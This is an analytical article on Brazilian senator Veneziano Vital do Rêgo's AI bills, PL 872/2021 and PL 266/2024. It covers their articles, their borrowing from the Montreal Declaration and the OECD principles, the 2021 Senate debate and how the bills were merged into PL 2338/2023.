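# Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo and Brazil's AI bill PL 872/2021

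## The senator and his record on artificial intelligence

Veneziano Vital do Rêgo (born 1970) is a Brazilian lawyer and politician who has represented the northeastern state of Paraíba in the Federal Senate since 2019. In March 2021 he filed PL 872/2021, one of the first bills in Brazil's Congress to propose general rules for artificial intelligence (AI). PL stands for *projeto de lei* (bill), and Congress cites bills by number and year. PL 872/2021 had only six articles, most of which set out ethical principles and guidelines for public policy.

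Veneziano's bill, PL 872/2021, never became law. Senators debated it in 2021, and a commission of jurists took it up with two other bills in 2022. On 10 December 2024 the Senate approved a much longer bill, PL 2338/2023, and shelved Veneziano's. On the same day it shelved his second AI bill, PL 266/2024, on the use of AI by doctors, lawyers and judges.

### Career

Veneziano comes from Campina Grande, an inland city in Paraíba, and has a law degree. He was a city councillor there from 1997 to 2004 and mayor from 2005 to the end of 2012, and became a federal deputy in 2015. In 2018 he left the Brazilian Democratic Movement (MDB), his party since 2004, for the Brazilian Socialist Party (PSB), and Paraíba's voters then elected him to the Senate for the first time. He rejoined the MDB in January 2021. Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers Congress, reported that his return and that of Senator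 Rose de Freitas brought the MDB to 15 seats, making it the largest group in the Senate.

Senado Federal's *2ª Reunião Preparatória* (2021), the record of the sitting of 2 February 2021, lists Veneziano as a candidate for first vice-president of the Senate for 2021 and 2022. He won, and so held a senior post when he filed PL 872/2021 less than six weeks later. The first vice-president presides when the Senate's president is away. The president at the time, Rodrigo Pacheco, later played a larger part in AI legislation. He set up the commission of jurists and is the formal author of PL 2338/2023.

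Veneziano was still first vice-president four years later, just before the leadership election of 1 February 2025 (Congresso em Foco, *Alcolumbre terá PL e PT na vice-presidência do Senado*). The official journal published the next day lists Eduardo Gomes in his place (Senado Federal, 2025). Gomes, a senator from Tocantins, had just spent more than a year in charge of the Senate's report on AI, which covered both of Veneziano's bills.

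Paraíba re-elected Veneziano on 4 October 2026 to the second of its two open Senate seats. With 99.08% of the votes counted, Senado Notícias' *João Azevedo e Veneziano são eleitos senadores pela Paraíba* (2026) reported 1,379,663 votes for João Azevedo of the PSB, twice elected governor of the state, and 963,515 for Veneziano. The new term runs from 1 February 2027 to 31 January 2035. The article calls Veneziano the Senate's current vice-president, though he had lost that post twenty months earlier. It lists regional development, infrastructure, stronger municipalities, education, health and the protection of workers among his causes. The list does not include AI, but a few lines written on election night are weak evidence of his priorities.

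### Brazil's AI policy in early 2021

Brazil had no general law on AI when Veneziano filed his first bill. It had, however, adhered in May 2019 to the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does not include Brazil. The recommendation is not legally binding and sets out principles such as transparency, safety and accountability. A national plan, the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA), followed in April 2021, a few weeks after the bill.

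A strategy of this sort can steer ministries and research money, but only a statute can give citizens a right to sue or put duties on companies. Publishing a strategy also does not guarantee that anyone carries it out. According to the official history in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 266, de 2024* (2024), the federal audit court, which monitored the strategy partly to warn of risks to its implementation, sent senators a decision from that monitoring in April 2024.

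Other legislators had already proposed AI bills. Senator Styvenson Valentim filed two in 2019, PL 5051/2019 on principles for the use of AI and PL 5691/2019 on a national AI policy. In the Chamber of Deputies, Eduardo Bismarck had filed PL 21/2020, which also consisted largely of principles. Veneziano's bill resembled these earlier ones, and all of them resembled the OECD's text. In a University of Brasília dissertation on Brazilian AI regulation from 2017 to 2024, Hungria concludes that the country has been looking for a hybrid model that combines global ethical principles with incentives for local technology.

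### How a bill passes through Congress

A bill must pass both houses of Brazil's Congress, the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies. A senator's bill starts in the Senate and, if approved, goes to the Chamber for review. If the Chamber changes the text, the bill returns to the Senate, which decides on the changes. Brazil's president then signs or vetoes the result. PL 872/2021 never left the Senate, but PL 2338/2023 went to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

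Most of the work on a bill happens before the full Senate votes, and much of it falls to the rapporteur (*relator*), the legislator who studies the bill, reports on it and proposes changes to its text. The rapporteur also recommends whether to accept, partly accept or reject each amendment that colleagues submit. The job carries considerable power because the committee votes on the rapporteur's report. Gomes was the rapporteur for the AI bills. He delivered a first report on 7 June 2024 and revised it repeatedly until his committee approved it on 5 December. Some Senate committees can settle a bill by themselves, but this one had to send its text to the full Senate.

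The Senate can examine and decide bills on related matters together, a procedure called joint processing (*tramitação conjunta*). On 21 February 2024, the Senate's presidency grouped ten AI bills under this procedure. One rapporteur then wrote a single report on all ten.

Senator Chico Rodrigues had two bills in the group, one on deceptive advertising made with AI and one on penalties for defamation and false identity. He asked the Senate to detach them, and its presidency did so on 26 June 2024, so they were not among the bills that the Senate shelved in December. Veneziano's two bills stayed in the group.

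As rapporteur for ten overlapping bills, Gomes took PL 2338/2023 as his base, added material from the others and produced a substitute (*substitutivo*), a new text that replaces the whole of a bill under consideration. A substitute is formally an amendment, and the Senate numbered this one Amendment 199. Senators could then propose amendments to the substitute, and a party could ask for a separate vote on any of them.

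Once the Senate had approved the substitute, the remaining bills in the group became prejudiced (*prejudicado*), the status of a bill shelved because the approval of another has made a vote on it pointless. The status does not reflect a bill's merits. Seven bills were archived in this way on 10 December 2024.

### Two bills and a committee seat

Veneziano's first bill was read on 12 March 2021, and its subject is the ethical framework and guidelines for developing and using AI in Brazil (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 872, de 2021*, 2021). Gomes later classed it among the bills that take an essentially principles-based approach, stating general values and aims and leaving their application to others.

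On 15 August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee on AI to examine the jurists' proposals and all related bills, and Veneziano became one of its 13 full members. All three of Paraíba's senators had full seats, which was unusual for a state of its size. The committee would review Veneziano's own bill and, soon, a second bill of his.

He filed PL 266/2024 on 15 February 2024, and six days later it was in the group of ten bills. Unlike the first, it contains hardly any general principles and instead inserts rules into four existing laws. Gomes goes through it article by article in his June 2024 report, printed in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024).

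The part on doctors would have amended the 2013 law on the practice of medicine. AI systems could help doctors provide health care as long as they preserved the doctors' autonomy. Using such a system without a doctor's supervision would count as the illegal practice of medicine. The Federal Council of Medicine, the profession's regulator, would supervise AI in medical practice and write the detailed rules.

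The bill applied the same pattern to lawyers through the 1994 statute that governs the profession and its bar association, the OAB. AI could assist lawyers as long as it didn't compromise their technical impartiality or professional independence. Anyone outside the OAB who used AI to perform acts that the law reserves for lawyers would be practising law illegally. The OAB's federal council would gain the power to regulate AI in legal work. The bill also added an article to the Penal Code to make the illegal practice of law a crime. The code already punishes people who practise medicine without a licence, so the bill needed no similar article for medicine.

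Judges got a different rule, in the Code of Civil Procedure. AI could help with procedural acts, but a judge would have to review any judgment, interlocutory decision (a ruling on a point that arises before the final judgment) or routine order prepared with its help. Without that review, the document itself would be void.

All three parts rest on the idea that AI may help a licensed professional but not replace one. This is easier to defend than the general rule Valentim had proposed in an amendment to PL 872/2021, under which AI systems would always be auxiliary to human decisions. Gomes rejected the amendment because many systems are designed to act without supervision. His examples included the automatic settings of a digital camera and the devices that protect electrical networks, which must react faster than a person can. Neither example applies to PL 266/2024, which covers only work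 that the law already reserves for qualified people.

The drafting raises problems, at least as Gomes summarises it. If any use of a medical AI system without a doctor's supervision is illegal practice, the rule might cover a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash, as well as a clinic that replaces its doctors with software. Veneziano probably didn't want to cover the patient, but Gomes mentions no exception. The rule for judges has a practical weakness because a party who suspects that nobody reviewed a ruling must first know that AI helped to write it, and Gomes mentions no duty to disclose this.

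Gomes counted PL 266/2024 among the bills that took a more prescriptive approach to specific aspects of AI. He wrote that its subject deserved a place in the new text even though PL 2338/2023 had not dealt with it. He then declared that his substitute had "incorporated and expanded" the proposal, because it confirmed the authority of sectoral regulators over AI in their own fields and created a national system to coordinate them with a central authority. Those provisions address the part of PL 266/2024 that gave powers to the medical council and the bar, but they do not obviously address the rest. His explanation did not mention the new crime or the provision making unreviewed rulings void.

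The committee's formal papers contain little evidence that Veneziano influenced the text. Senators filed 243 amendments to PL 2338/2023 and its substitute, and he was the lead author of none, judging by the names given in Gomes's report and in the Senado Federal history of PL 266/2024. He could have negotiated with the rapporteur without leaving a written record. He may also have co-signed another senator's amendment. Amendment 243, which reached the Senate on the day of the final vote, came from Senator Rogério Carvalho "and others", whom the entry does not name. The leadership of the Workers' Party (PT) asked for a separate vote on that amendment.

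## What the bill would have required, and how it differed from two others

PL 872/2021 has six articles and takes up barely two pages in the Senado Federal's official print. The heading above Art. 1 still has the year 2020, which suggests that the draft predates 2021.

### The six articles

Art. 1 only states the subject, the use of AI in Brazil. Art. 2 lists four foundations for the law: respect for ethics, human rights, democratic values and diversity; the protection of personal data and privacy; transparent, reliable and secure systems; and human intervention whenever necessary. Art. 3 adds three objectives: inclusive growth and sustainable development; research and entrepreneurship; and better and more efficient services for the population. Neither Art. 2 nor Art. 3 requires a person or company to do anything, though a judge could use both to interpret the rest of the law.

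Art. 4 of the bill sets seven requirements for AI "solutions" (*soluções*), covering autonomy, diversity, solidarity, democratic scrutiny, human intervention, unbiased and traceable decisions, and risk management.

Art. 5 sets seven public policy guidelines for the federal government, the states, the Federal District and the municipalities. They should promote digital education, train workers in information technology and AI, and ensure that the country adopts AI gradually. They should also encourage investment in AI research within Brazil, promote cooperation between public bodies, industry and research centres, and support digital start-ups and innovation, with tax incentives for companies that invest in research. The last guideline, on training technology professionals in AI, nearly repeats the one on training workers. Art. 5 names no ministry, deadline or budget, and it doesn't specify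 a tax, rate or amount for the incentives. Congress or the government would have had to create the incentives separately.

Under Article 6, the law would have taken effect the day it was published, leaving anyone running an AI system no time to adapt.

Only Art. 4, then, could bind a system, and legal theorists have long debated whether a duty without a penalty binds anyone. In a 2021 note on PL 21/2020 as originally filed, *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, Salomão, Leme and other Brazilian judges and researchers argued that the text was law rather than a recommendation because it imposed duties on public and private agents, even though it fixed no penalties and left responsibilities unclear. Their reasoning gives some support to Art. 4, which also uses the word "must". But PL 21/2020 had an article on the duties of people and organisations dealing with AI, whereas Art. 4 of Veneziano's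 bill places the duty on the "solution", which is software and cannot be sued.

### What the text leaves out

The bill does not define AI, so a court could not tell from its text whether the term covers a spreadsheet formula that ranks job applicants or only systems that learn from data. The OECD recommendation that Veneziano cites opens with a definition he could have used.

The bill also does not distinguish developers from users. Suppose a software company sells a hiring tool to a supermarket chain, the chain trains it on its own personnel records, and the tool then favours men. Either firm could have caused the bias, and Art. 4 gives no basis for deciding which one is responsible.

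PL 872/2021 would have applied the same seven requirements to a program that recommends films and one that reads mammograms. A risk-based law would treat them differently, because its duties grow with the harm a use of AI could do. PL 2338/2023 sorts systems by level of risk, as Brasil de Fato reported in *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024).

Finally, Veneziano proposed no supervisory body, no penalties and no rule on who pays for damage. These are the most serious gaps, because courts can work out the meaning of a vague word over time only if someone has a reason to bring cases, and the bill gave people very little to claim.

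### Growth figures from another economy

Veneziano's justification, the explanatory note that accompanies a Brazilian bill, is mostly about growth. He cites research by the consulting firm Accenture, according to which AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035 and raise productivity by up to 40%. He notes that other countries already have AI strategies and concludes that Brazil needs a law. He gives no example of harm from AI, even though the bill is about ethics.

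The figures come from Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate* (2016), a press release more than four years old when he filed the bill. Accenture modelled 12 developed economies. Its *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth* lists the United States, Japan and ten European countries, so the research contained no estimate for Brazil.

Growth would not double even in all twelve of those countries. It would rise from 2.6% to 4.6% a year in the United States and from 2.5% to 3.9% in Britain. The 40% was an upper figure for labour productivity. The projections came from comparing a baseline with a scenario in which the economy had already absorbed AI, which might be the hardest step for a developing country. These figures give no reason to expect the promised growth in Brazil, though that does not make a law on AI a bad idea.

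### Where the seven requirements came from

In the other half of the justification for *Bill of Law No. 872 of 2021* (2021), Vital do Rêgo writes, in the English translation, that the aim is "to internalize in our legal system the ethical frameworks and guidelines" behind the use of AI around the world. He singles out two of them, the Montreal Declaration and the OECD recommendation.

The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists ten ethical principles that came out of a consultation with citizens, experts, officials and companies. Its drafters called the principles "general and abstract", but thought people could translate them into political language and interpret them legally. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments.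 The OECD (2019) also issued a two-page summary, and some of the bill's wording is closer to the summary than to the recommendation.

| Requirement in Art. 4 | Closest passage | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| I. Respect people's autonomy | Montréal Declaration, principle 2: "respecting people's autonomy" | The aim of increasing people's control over their lives is gone |
| II. Be compatible with social and cultural diversity and leave personal lifestyle choices free | Montréal Declaration, principle 7: "compatible with maintaining social and cultural diversity"; no limits on "lifestyle choices or personal experiences" | Almost nothing |
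| III. Preserve the bonds of solidarity between peoples and between generations | Montréal Declaration, principle 4: "bonds of solidarity among people and generations" | "People" has become "peoples" |
| IV. Be open to democratic scrutiny, with debate and control by the population | Montréal Declaration, principle 5: "democratic scrutiny, debate, and control" | The criteria of intelligibility, justifiability and accessibility are gone |
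| V. Contain security and protection tools that allow human intervention | OECD summary: safeguards "enabling human intervention where necessary" | An example of a safeguard has become a requirement for every system |
| VI. Provide traceable decisions without discriminatory or prejudiced bias | OECD recommendation: "traceability" of datasets, processes and decisions. Montréal Declaration, principle 6: AI that does not "create, reinforce, or reproduce discrimination" | A rule about design and training has become a rule about results |
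| VII. Follow governance standards for the continuous management and mitigation of potential risks | OECD summary: "potential risks should be continually assessed and managed" | The bill refers to standards without naming any |

The first four requirements closely translate the Montreal Declaration, probably from the English version. The bill matches the English in two places where the official Portuguese version, the *Declaração de Montreal pelo Desenvolvimento Responsável da Inteligência Artificial* (2018), differs. The bill has *estilo de vida* (lifestyle) where the Portuguese version has *escolhas de vida* (life choices), and *vínculos de solidariedade* (bonds of solidarity) where the Portuguese version has *relações solidárias*.

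That would also explain the one real change of meaning. The bill changes the Portuguese version's solidarity between *pessoas* (persons) to solidarity between *povos* (peoples or nations). In the original, principle 4 is about matters such as loneliness, a patient's relationship with family and medical staff, and jobs that depend on human contact. It is hard to see how an AI product could preserve solidarity between nations, or how a judge would decide that one had failed to. A slip in translation seems more likely than a deliberate change.

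The last three requirements draw mainly on the OECD's summary, and partly on the Montreal Declaration for discrimination. The summary's wording was easy to find, since AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reproduced nearly the same sentences. Art. 2 probably also draws on the summary, since its phrase "human intervention, whenever necessary" follows the summary closely.

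Veneziano left out the parts of the Montréal Declaration and the OECD recommendation that would have helped individuals most. Under principle 5 of the declaration, anyone affected by an important AI decision should get a justification in language they understand. Under the OECD recommendation, people should get enough plain information to challenge a decision that harms them. The recommendation also has a separate accountability principle, under which the organisations and individuals behind a system answer for how it works. The bill includes transparency as a foundation but has nothing on explanation, challenge or accountability. When the OECD revised its recommendation in 2024, it moved traceability and risk management, both of which Veneziano had borrowed, under the accountability principle.

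### Two other bills

The first of the three bills, Valentim's *Bill of Law No. 5051 of 2019* (2019), has seven articles and is mainly about work. It aims to reconcile the value of human labour with economic development, and its central rule is that AI may only assist human decisions. The person who supervises a system is liable for the damage it causes.

Veneziano doesn't mention Valentim in his justification, but he evidently knew the earlier bill or shared a source with it. The opening words of Art. 5 are almost the same in both bills, and the guideline on gradual adoption is identical in Portuguese. But Valentim wanted policies for the "protection and training" of workers, while Veneziano included only training. Valentim's foundations include the possibility of auditing systems, where Veneziano's include security. Valentim also wanted the state to regulate AI applications proactively,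 and PL 872/2021 has no such guideline.

Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from Ceará, filed PL 21/2020 in February 2020. The Chamber passed it on 29 September 2021 in a substitute text by Luisa Canziani, a deputy from Paraná. Aides to the Digital Front, a parliamentary group that Canziani came to head the month after the vote, told researchers at the University of Brasília that the Chamber had hurried so that the Senate would not pass Veneziano's bill first (Silva, Pita and Costa, 2022, in *Perspectivas e tendências regulatórias da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*).

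Bismarck's version had 16 articles, including separate ones on the rights of affected people and the duties of agents. The text that the Chamber of Deputies approved has ten and leaves out those separate articles. It is still the most detailed of the three bills, covering chatbots, regulatory sandboxes, self-regulation and copyright. It allows AI to be trained on protected works if this does not affect the owner's normal exploitation of them.

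| | PL 5051/2019 (Valentim) | PL 872/2021 (Veneziano) | PL 21/2020 (Bismarck, as passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | None | None | A computer-based system that works towards human-defined goals and can learn to interpret its surroundings; fixed-parameter automation is outside the law |
| Human oversight | AI only assists human decisions; supervision must fit the gravity of the decision | Systems must contain tools for human intervention | Respect for human dignity, but no duty of supervision or review |
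| Liability | The supervisor is liable | No rule | Future rules should normally require fault; towards consumers, agents are liable without fault for their part in the harm |
| Discrimination | Equality and diversity are foundations; no specific rule | Decisions must be free of discriminatory bias | Reduce the possibility of discriminatory use; a recommendation to look for and reduce unlawful bias |
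| The state's role | Protect and train workers, ensure gradual adoption, regulate proactively | Promote education, training, research and tax incentives; ensure gradual adoption | Promote investment; make specific rules only when "absolutely necessary", by sector and in proportion to risk |
| Enforcement | No agency or fines; claims for damages | No agency, fines or special claim for damages | Sectoral bodies monitor risks; no fines |

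PL 872/2021 is the strictest of the three bills on discrimination. Its requirement has no exceptions and applies regardless of intent, while the equivalent in PL 21/2020 is partly a recommendation. This helps explain why people close to the technology industry wanted to stop the bill even though it had no penalties. When a law places a broad duty on an undefined class of products, companies have to guess how courts will apply it, and they may dislike that more than a longer law with clearer limits.

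PL 5051/2019 has the simplest liability rule. Valentim wrote in his justification that liability would always lie with the system's human supervisor, but "supervisor" is a poor word because it could mean an employee with little money and no say in the design. Parentoni, Valentini and Alves (2020), in *Panorama da regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, found some merit in Valentim's bill but criticized it for legal errors and for fitting poorly with how AI works in practice. They thought Bismarck's original text was more complete and precise.

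The lawyer Rafael De Conti later made a broader complaint about ordinary statutes that repeat constitutional values such as equality and freedom. De Conti argued that repeating these values makes them emptier, because nobody can tell what they require in a given case (De Conti (2022), in *Parecer sobre a Normatização de Inteligência Artificial (IA) no Brasil*). De Conti was commenting on Art. 2 of Valentim's bill, but the point applies equally to Art. 2 of Veneziano's. It is weaker against Art. 4, since a duty to make decisions traceable adds something new. De Conti proposed registering each AI system as a legal person with its own capital, so that victims could claim on that capital first and on the system's creators afterwards.

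Art. 9 of the Chamber's bill also reserves legislation on AI to the federal level, which would have put state AI laws in doubt. According to Silva and colleagues, Ceará, Bismarck's state, had passed such a law in 2021, requiring human supervision of all AI systems. Veneziano's bill gave guidelines to states and municipalities without restricting what they could legislate.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model trained on its past loans to decide who gets credit. The bank turns down a woman from a poor neighbourhood. The model has no data on race, but she suspects that it uses her postcode as a proxy for race.

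Brazil's general data protection law already lets her request a review of decisions made solely by automated means, including decisions about her credit profile. The important difference between the bills is how much each would have added to existing law.

Under PL 5051/2019, a woman refused a loan could object that the bank's model had decided on its own, when the bill allows it only to assist. The bank would probably answer that an employee had confirmed the refusal. She could then argue that a click on a screen is too little supervision for a loan decision, because the bill ties the form of supervision to the gravity of the decision. If she proved damage, the supervisor would have to compensate her, but the court would first have to decide whether the supervisor was the employee or the bank. The bill has no specific ban on discriminatory decisions, so to challenge discrimination she would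 have to rely on its general references to equality and diversity. She could not demand an explanation, and no agency would impose fines.

Of the three bills, PL 872/2021 gives her the best argument but the weakest means of using it. Art. 4 requires decisions without discriminatory bias, and a model that penalises her postcode could breach it even if nobody at the bank intended this. The decision must also be traceable, but she has no right to see the trace. The system must include tools for human intervention, though the bank doesn't have to use them when a customer asks.

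The bank could blame the company that built the model, or argue that a statistical credit score is not AI, and the bill does not settle either point. The bill also sets no penalties, so she would have to sue under general civil or consumer law and cite Art. 4 as the standard the bank had failed to meet. A sympathetic judge might accept that argument, but she would still need evidence that only the bank holds.

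Under PL 21/2020, the bank would find it harder to deny that the model is AI, because the bill's definition expressly includes supervised machine learning and statistical methods. A scorecard with fixed rules written by hand would fall outside it. She could demand the name of the company responsible for operating the system. If the model posed a significant risk to fundamental rights, she could also ask for the general criteria behind it, excluding any trade secrets. She might learn from those criteria that location counts, but not why the bank refused her in particular.

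Her discrimination argument is weaker than under Veneziano's bill, because the relevant principle concerns the use of AI for discriminatory purposes, and she suspects the discrimination is a side effect. Her claim for compensation is stronger, because if the court treated the application as a consumer relationship, the bank would be liable for its share of the harm without proof of fault. She would still have to show that the model caused the harm. She could also complain to the sector's regulator, presumably the Central Bank, which would monitor how banks managed AI risks and could ask for information about their safeguards in high-risk cases. Any fine would have to be imposed under banking, consumer or data protection law.

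## From the Senate debate of 2021 to the jurists' commission of 2022

PL 872/2021 came closest to a vote on 26 May 2021. The Senate was meeting remotely because of the pandemic, and under its emergency rules the bill went to the full Senate without passing through a committee. On 25 May the Senate put the bill on the next day's agenda and made Eduardo Gomes its rapporteur, according to Senado Federal's record of the bill. Senators had until 2 p.m. on 26 May to propose amendments. They proposed 17, and the Senate withdrew the bill from the agenda the same day.

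Gomes could hardly have written a serious opinion on 17 amendments in an afternoon. He and 22 other senators, not including Veneziano, asked for a debate with outside experts, and the Senate agreed on 27 May. Senator Eduardo Girão, who chaired the debate, explained at the start that the amendments would have widened the bill considerably (Senado Federal, *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos*, 2021).

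### The 17 amendments

Eight senators wrote the amendments, and Weverton, a senator from Maranhão, wrote six of them. A year later, *Contribuições escritas a respeito dos Projetos de Lei* (Sarlet, Corrêa and Oliveira, 2022) commented on the bill and reproduced the wording of several amendments. It printed some of these as part of the bill's "current text", although the Senate had approved none. Its version of Art. 4 therefore requires explainable decisions and bans the use of AI to spread fake news, neither of which is in Veneziano's Art. 4.

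| Aim | What senators proposed |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Before anyone uses AI in public or consumer services, a study of its effect on employment and proof that it benefits society; broader employment policies for workers who are retraining |
| Disinformation | A ban on AI that promotes fake news, intolerance, violence or prejudice (Weverton) |
| Risk assessment | An amendment on assessing risks (Jean Paul Prates); dialogue with civil society and universities to identify risks and impacts |
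| Explainability | Decisions that promote the transparency and explainability of the model (Rogério Carvalho) |
| Human supervision | AI may only assist human decisions, and the supervisor is liable for damage (Styvenson Valentim) |
| Definition and pace | A definition of AI (Weverton); removal of the guideline on gradual adoption (Rose de Freitas) |
| Inclusion and innovation | Education for people with disabilities and for adults who missed school; incentives for start-ups |

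The amendment's requirement for an employment study would have changed the bill most. A shop that wanted to use a chatbot to answer customers would first have had to study the effect on its staff and then prove that society would benefit. The amendment did not say who would judge this proof. Veneziano's text contained no comparable condition.

Valentim's amendment, number 17, repeated the central article of his own PL 5051/2019. A day earlier, he had also asked the Senate to process the two bills jointly, as another way to get his rule into the law. Rose de Freitas wanted to remove an obstacle to AI adoption, while the employment study would have added a much larger one. Gomes therefore could not have satisfied everyone by accepting part of each proposal.

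### Vague duties

The debate took place by video on 16 July 2021 and lasted just over four hours. Twelve guests had five minutes each for their opening remarks. Four came from federal ministries and four from technology trade associations, but only one from a university. Nobody represented a trade union or a consumer group, although several of the amendments were about jobs.

Jackline Conca, who worked on innovation policy at the Economy Ministry, made the most detailed criticism of the wording. She said that terms such as "autonomy", "traceable decisions" and "gradual adoption" were unclear and would create legal uncertainty. She also criticised the bill for treating citizens, companies and public bodies alike, and asked how the public could exercise democratic scrutiny over an algorithm that controls factory sensors.

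Conca contrasted software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance with facial recognition in policing. The maintenance example counts against Art. 4, which requires every AI solution to be open to democratic scrutiny and to let the population debate and control it, with no exception for machines that affect nobody outside the building. A court might read an exception into the article, but a manufacturer could not count on that. Democratic scrutiny makes obvious sense for facial recognition, and the bill would have been better if it had limited the duty to such uses.

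Two of Conca's other points are weaker. She worried that the bill imposed duties on citizens who may not know they are using AI, but Art. 4 places its duties on the "solutions" and does not mention their users. She also objected that many products used in Brazil come from abroad, but any national law on online services faces that problem, and she called it a familiar dilemma.

### Human supervision

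Loren Spíndola, speaking for Abes, the Brazilian association of software companies, argued that requiring human supervision for every application would block innovation. She asked senators to imagine a spam filter that needed a person to confirm each unwanted message, and a pacemaker that needed a doctor's approval before it acted.

The bill did not require a person to approve each decision. Art. 2 refers to human intervention "whenever necessary", and Art. 4 would require tools that allow it. A spam filter already has such a tool if the user can move a message back to the inbox, and a pacemaker probably has one if a cardiologist can adjust it. Spíndola's objection still applies to Art. 4 because it would require the tools in every system, including those where they would add cost and serve no purpose.

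Her examples apply better to Valentim's amendment. Rafael Krug of Fenainfo, a federation of IT companies, directed most of his criticism at that amendment. He said that under amendment 17 a city with AI-controlled traffic lights would need an officer at every junction, and farmers would have to fly alongside their drones. He also showed pictures of defective coffee beans that AI could detect but a person could not.

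Krug exaggerated. Under Valentim's text, the form of supervision would have depended on the type and seriousness of the decision, so one operator in a control room might have been enough for the traffic lights. But the same text required AI *always* to be auxiliary to human decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a driverless car. Gomes later rejected the amendment for similar reasons.

Spíndola also attacked the guideline on gradual adoption, which she said would hold back mature and reliable products. But Art. 5 is directed at governments, so a company could have launched products at any speed until an authority turned the guideline into a rule. She had better reason to fear how a ministry or city might apply it, because the bill uses the word "guaranteeing" for gradual adoption and gives no criteria.

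### Risk, bias and penalties

Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, correctly identified problems that rewording individual phrases could not fix. The bill had no levels of risk, she said, so it put a Netflix film recommendation in the same category as a recommended medical procedure. It also set no fines and did not say which public body would inspect AI systems, or whether inspection would be central or divided by sector.

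On bias, she described most current AI as a statistical model of probability that learns from examples. If the examples reflect prejudice in society, so will the results, and the developer's own decisions can add more bias. She argued that developers can reduce bias but cannot eliminate it with the techniques available. Igor Luna Louro of the Brazilian Chamber of the Digital Economy made the same point about speech recognition. Developers first tuned it to adult American speakers, and it then struggled with teenagers' slang and British accents.

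Read literally, Art. 4 is impossible to comply with because it requires decisions "without discriminatory or prejudiced bias". A judge could narrow this to discrimination that the law already forbids, but a developer would still not know how much testing is enough. A rule about testing would have been easier to follow and enforce.

Kaufman also said that models change as they take in new data, so a system that complies with the law on its first day may not comply later. Veneziano's bill partly addressed this in Art. 4, which requires governance standards for continuous risk management, but the bill did not name any standards.

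Kaufman's argument about length was less convincing. When a member of the public asked whether PL 872/2021 or PL 21/2020 was better, she replied that both had the same defects and compared their four and seven pages with the 108 pages of the European Commission's April 2021 proposal. But she had just described the European text as vague and full of gaps, so page count is weak evidence of a bill's quality.

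Waldemar Ortunho, head of the national data protection authority (ANPD), said an AI law should include accountability, a supervisory body and rules in proportion to risk. Spíndola agreed about basing rules on risk but not about copying Europe's plans for a regulator. She also didn't want to leave the subject to the ANPD, because AI uses weather, farm and industrial data as well as personal data.

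### Whether to legislate yet

Fabricio da Mota Alves, who represented the Senate on the national data protection council, gave the bill its best defence. He praised Veneziano and Valentim for starting with general principles. With no international agreement on how to regulate AI, he said, a complete proposal might not have won enough support in the Senate. But he thought a law would also need documentation, inspection and penalties, and he suggested that the ANPD might enforce it. He defended the bill as a way to open the discussion, and his speech gives little support for passing it as it stood.

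The government's representatives differed in emphasis. Henrique Miguel of the science ministry said a legal framework was fundamental among the 73 actions in the national AI strategy. Luis Felipe Monteiro, the secretary for digital government, thought the greatest risk to Brazil was a law that stopped it from developing the technology, but he considered the bill's ethical principles worthwhile.

Sergio Paulo Gallindo, head of the technology association Brasscom, said that people could already claim damages under the Civil Code and that the state should focus on investment and training. Louro compared AI in 2021 to the internet in the 1970s. Brazil didn't pass its internet law until 2014, and he believed that earlier restrictions would have deprived the country of many benefits. He would accept a law of general guidelines that left the details to specialised agencies such as the civil aviation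 regulator. Veneziano's bill was fairly close to this, but Louro didn't endorse it.

Gomes did not speak but sent written questions, including whether it made sense to pass an AI law when the data protection law was so new that its penalties would apply only from August 2021. Marcio Migon, coordinator of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, said the simple answer was no. Senator Izalci Lucas, who had spent years working on the internet law as a deputy, said the AI bill should not be approved that year and perhaps not the next. Senator Esperidião Amin wanted any law to include a periodic review. Girão had begun by suggesting a decision in the second half of 2021, but after Kaufman objected to the haste, he apologised and agreed that the Senate needed many more debates.

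Veneziano did not speak in the debate on his own bill, according to the Senado Federal's transcript, so nobody answered Spíndola by pointing to the words "whenever necessary" or explained what democratic scrutiny was supposed to mean for a machine. Girão had Amin's remarks sent to Veneziano, who may have followed the discussion or dealt with Gomes privately. Veneziano was also a minor public figure in the later debate over AI law, though he was one of the 14 senators who signed Amendment 243, on children and adolescents, in December 2024.

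### Three bills together

The Chamber of Deputies passed PL 21/2020 in September 2021, which left the Senate with three competing bills of general principles. In October Senator Rodrigo Cunha asked that the science and technology committee examine Veneziano's bill. In November a parliamentary group for entrepreneurship wrote to urge the Senate to approve the Chamber's bill.

On 3 February 2022 the Senate's presidency ordered joint processing of all three bills. It was acting on Valentim's May 2021 request to join his bill with Veneziano's, and it added the bill from the Chamber. After that, PL 872/2021 had little chance of passing alone.

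The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, then set up the jurists' commission through official act no. 4 of 2022. The commission was to help prepare a substitute for the three bills, with principles, rules and guidelines for the development and use of AI. It could therefore write a new text without having to choose one of the existing bills.

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur. Sarlet and colleagues list 16 other members, including Mota Alves, the consumer law scholar Claudia Lima Marques and Bruno Bioni, founder of the organisation Data Privacy Brasil. Several members specialised in data protection, which may have influenced the result. Brazil's data protection law already combined individual rights with a supervisory authority and fines, and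 PL 872/2021 had none of these.

### Hearings and written submissions

The commission began its public hearings on 28 April 2022 with three panels on how to define and classify AI. The next day's panels covered economic benefits, experience in particular sectors, and risk. Speakers had 15 minutes each, three times as long as in the Senate's debate. They came from a wider range of organisations, including the banking federation and Instituto Alana, which works on children's rights.

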